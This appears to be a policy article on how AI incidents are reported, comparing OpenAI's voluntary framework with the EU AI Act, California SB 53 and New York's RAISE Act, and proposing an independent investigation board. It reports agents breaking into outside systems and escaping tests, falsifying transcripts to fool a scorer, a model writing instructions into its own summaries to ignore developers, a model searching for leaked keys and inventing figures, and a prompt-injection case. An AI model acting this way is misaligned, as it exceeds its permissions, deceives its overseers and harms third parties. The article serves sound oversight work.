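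Outsiders found many of the cases. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers used the wiki's edit history to rebuild deleted pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

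Even the people affected by an incident may learn of it late. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said that OpenAI's agents broke into a government health data portal in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it on September 10 in an email to a general government inbox.

### OpenAI's own rules

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published a voluntary procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the company will report a case publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases that involve third parties, will take longer. OpenAI may issue an early notice, but security, legal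 and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who want to disclose a case and are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

The short deadlines therefore apply mainly to incidents inside the company. Incidents that harm others, where outsiders most need an explanation, will usually take longer to report. The deadlines also have no effect until someone notices an incident. The earliest of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day had happened the previous October.

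Two of the six cases show how easily outsiders could mistake the cause. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. An investigator who found one in an agent's context would probably suspect prompt injection. In the other, a model looked for exposed access keys on GitHub, failed to get the earnings data it needed and invented the figures. A user who saw only the figures would call this a hallucination and would not know that the model had searched for keys.

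### What the law requires

The main reporting laws set short deadlines, but most require little evidence of the cause. The EU code of practice in the table is a set of voluntary commitments. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Cause or evidence required? |
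|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider must investigate, but the first report may be incomplete |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, in the final report |
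| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No, only a short description and why the incident qualifies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | No, only a short description and why the incident qualifies |

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, note that Article 73 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The article may have little practical effect until the postponed requirements for high-risk systems begin to apply. Providers must report once they establish a causal link between their system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Rolling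 the system back before reporting could therefore create a legal problem as well as destroy evidence.

The Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 in September 2025. Under the draft, an indirect link is enough, for example when a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. A provider therefore cannot escape the duty just because a person made the last decision.

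The code of practice calls for far more detail about causes than the other rules. The first report describes the chain of events and the model's involvement. The final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, must include a root-cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. These reports go to the Commission's AI Office, so the public and the injured party may never see them.

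California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only a narrow set of events. Most involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualifies. The agents broke through OpenAI's controls and falsified parts of their transcripts, but wherever Wijk and colleagues found a stated motive, it was to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. California exempts reports made under SB 53 from its public records law.

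New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the start of the same year. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors who check every year might notice that a company keeps too few logs to explain an incident, a problem that a report written after the incident can't fix.

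### The Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine the developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore obtain records that the companies left out of their voluntary disclosures.

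The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. However, it excludes testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI never planned to test its agents on Hugging Face's servers, so the dispute may depend on whether a laboratory test becomes real-world testing when its agents unexpectedly reach outside systems. The exemption seems stronger for the research prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which became a commercial product.

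A ruling that the exemption applies would leave a large gap, because many of the most serious known incidents happened in tests, where companies often remove safeguards on purpose.

### One report for safety and security

Existing reporting systems usually treat safety and security separately. Safety means protecting people from the AI system, and security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Security reports are therefore expected to include more information about an attacker. A company that doesn't yet know the cause of an incident can't tell which kind of report to write, and the deadline may pass before it finds out.

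The intrusion at Hugging Face looked like only a security incident until OpenAI connected it to its own test agents, which made it a safety incident as well. If both companies had sent hostnames and account names to one confidential office, that office could have compared them. This would have worked only if OpenAI had reported the break-in to its own server in late June.

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what a report about a compromised agent should contain. They build on the work of Ezell and colleagues, who concentrated on incidents without an attacker, and add information that helps to find one:

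- what the agent read from its memory and wrote to it, which may reveal tampering
- which tasks it passed to other agents, and which of them it trusted
- how a group of agents was connected, and what messages they exchanged

The paper concerns security incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues think the same description of the agent could serve for safety incidents, and mention OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins as examples. A company could then use the same form of first report for both kinds of incident, describing the agent and the events and marking the cause as unknown. If there turned out to be an attacker, it would add those details later.

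They also warn that someone who plants false entries in an agent's memory over many months may go undetected until the EU's minimum six-month period for keeping logs has ended.

### An independent investigation board

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Reporting systems usually aim either to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable, but rarely both, because people who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer what they know. American aviation separates the two aims. NASA, rather than the agency that regulates airlines, collects confidential reports from aviation workers, and the NTSB investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone. The NTSB also gives companies a reason to cooperate by letting them take part in investigations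 and learn what the investigators find.

METR proposed something similar for AI on July 28, 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Companies would log all cases in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions, and independent investigators would examine the most serious cases in more depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A board with legal powers could go further than METR did by setting its own dates, examining the company's response and ordering the company to keep the model available for tests.

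A common objection is that logs can reveal training methods, customers' data and the reasoning text that companies protect from competitors. This is a good reason to limit publication, but not to deny a board access, since its staff can read confidential records and publish their conclusions. The board would have to justify each omission, whereas OpenAI could remove any non-public detail from Wijk and colleagues' report.

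Liability is harder to deal with. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A company in this position has good reason to have lawyers check every sentence about a cause. In transport, US law reduces the problem by barring the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages. Courts can still use the underlying facts, so injured parties can still make their case. The same rule would suit AI, but companies would remain somewhat cautious because it would not protect them from regulators or criminal charges.

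Disclosure can also help attackers. Wei and Heim note that sharing security weaknesses carries risks, while sharing safety hazards is essential for learning. An AI incident often involves both. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds that reports may leak data and that attackers may target the reporting system itself to find unrepaired weaknesses. Delaying disclosure until the repair is ready avoids most of these risks. OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about a weakness that OpenAI's agents had exploited, and could explain that agents had broken into the server without publishing instructions for doing the same. But a company can also use security as a pretext for withholding information, so an outside party should know what the company is withholding and until when.

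A board could not investigate tens of thousands of cases, so it would need a threshold, such as harm to another organisation. It would have to leave the rest to the companies' logs and occasional sampling. It could still examine the cases in which it is hardest to tell whether a company's interests influenced the cause it stated.

### What a disclosure needs

Companies can publish far more than SB 53 requires without giving away their models. The table covers the shop whose assistant gave out a wrong bank account number. It shows what the shop could publish and how someone else could use each field to test the shop's explanation. The details are invented.

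| Field | The shop's entry | What others can test |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and confidence | The notice caused the wrong answers (high confidence); somebody planted it on purpose (medium) | Whether the evidence supports both claims |
| Timeline | Notice added November 11 at 02:14; first wrong answer at 08:30; notice removed November 12 | Whether customers' chats fit these times |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, scaffolding and settings in use | Whether others with the same versions saw the fault |
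| Input | Full context of one wrong answer, with personal data masked | Whether the answer returns in a replay |
| Experiment | Wrong number in 41 of 200 replies with the notice, 0 of 200 without it | Whether a repeat gives similar counts |
| Alternatives | The deployment's log doesn't list the notice; the number never appears without it | Whether these facts exclude a faulty deployment and a hallucination |
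| Permissions | Every supplier could add files to the folder | Whether other shops have the same weakness |
| Search | All conversations from October 13 to November 12 | Whether earlier cases may be missing |
| Information withheld | Name of the supplier, until the police have finished; hash of the full log | Whether a log produced later is the same one |
| Outside check | Reviewer's name, payment, questions in scope and who could redact | How independent the review was |

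The shop should list the supplier's account as the source of the notice, but not call the supplier the attacker until it knows who was using the account. If it later finds that an employee of the supplier uploaded the wrong file by mistake, it should correct what it said about who was responsible and leave the original version online, so readers can see what changed and which new evidence led to the change.
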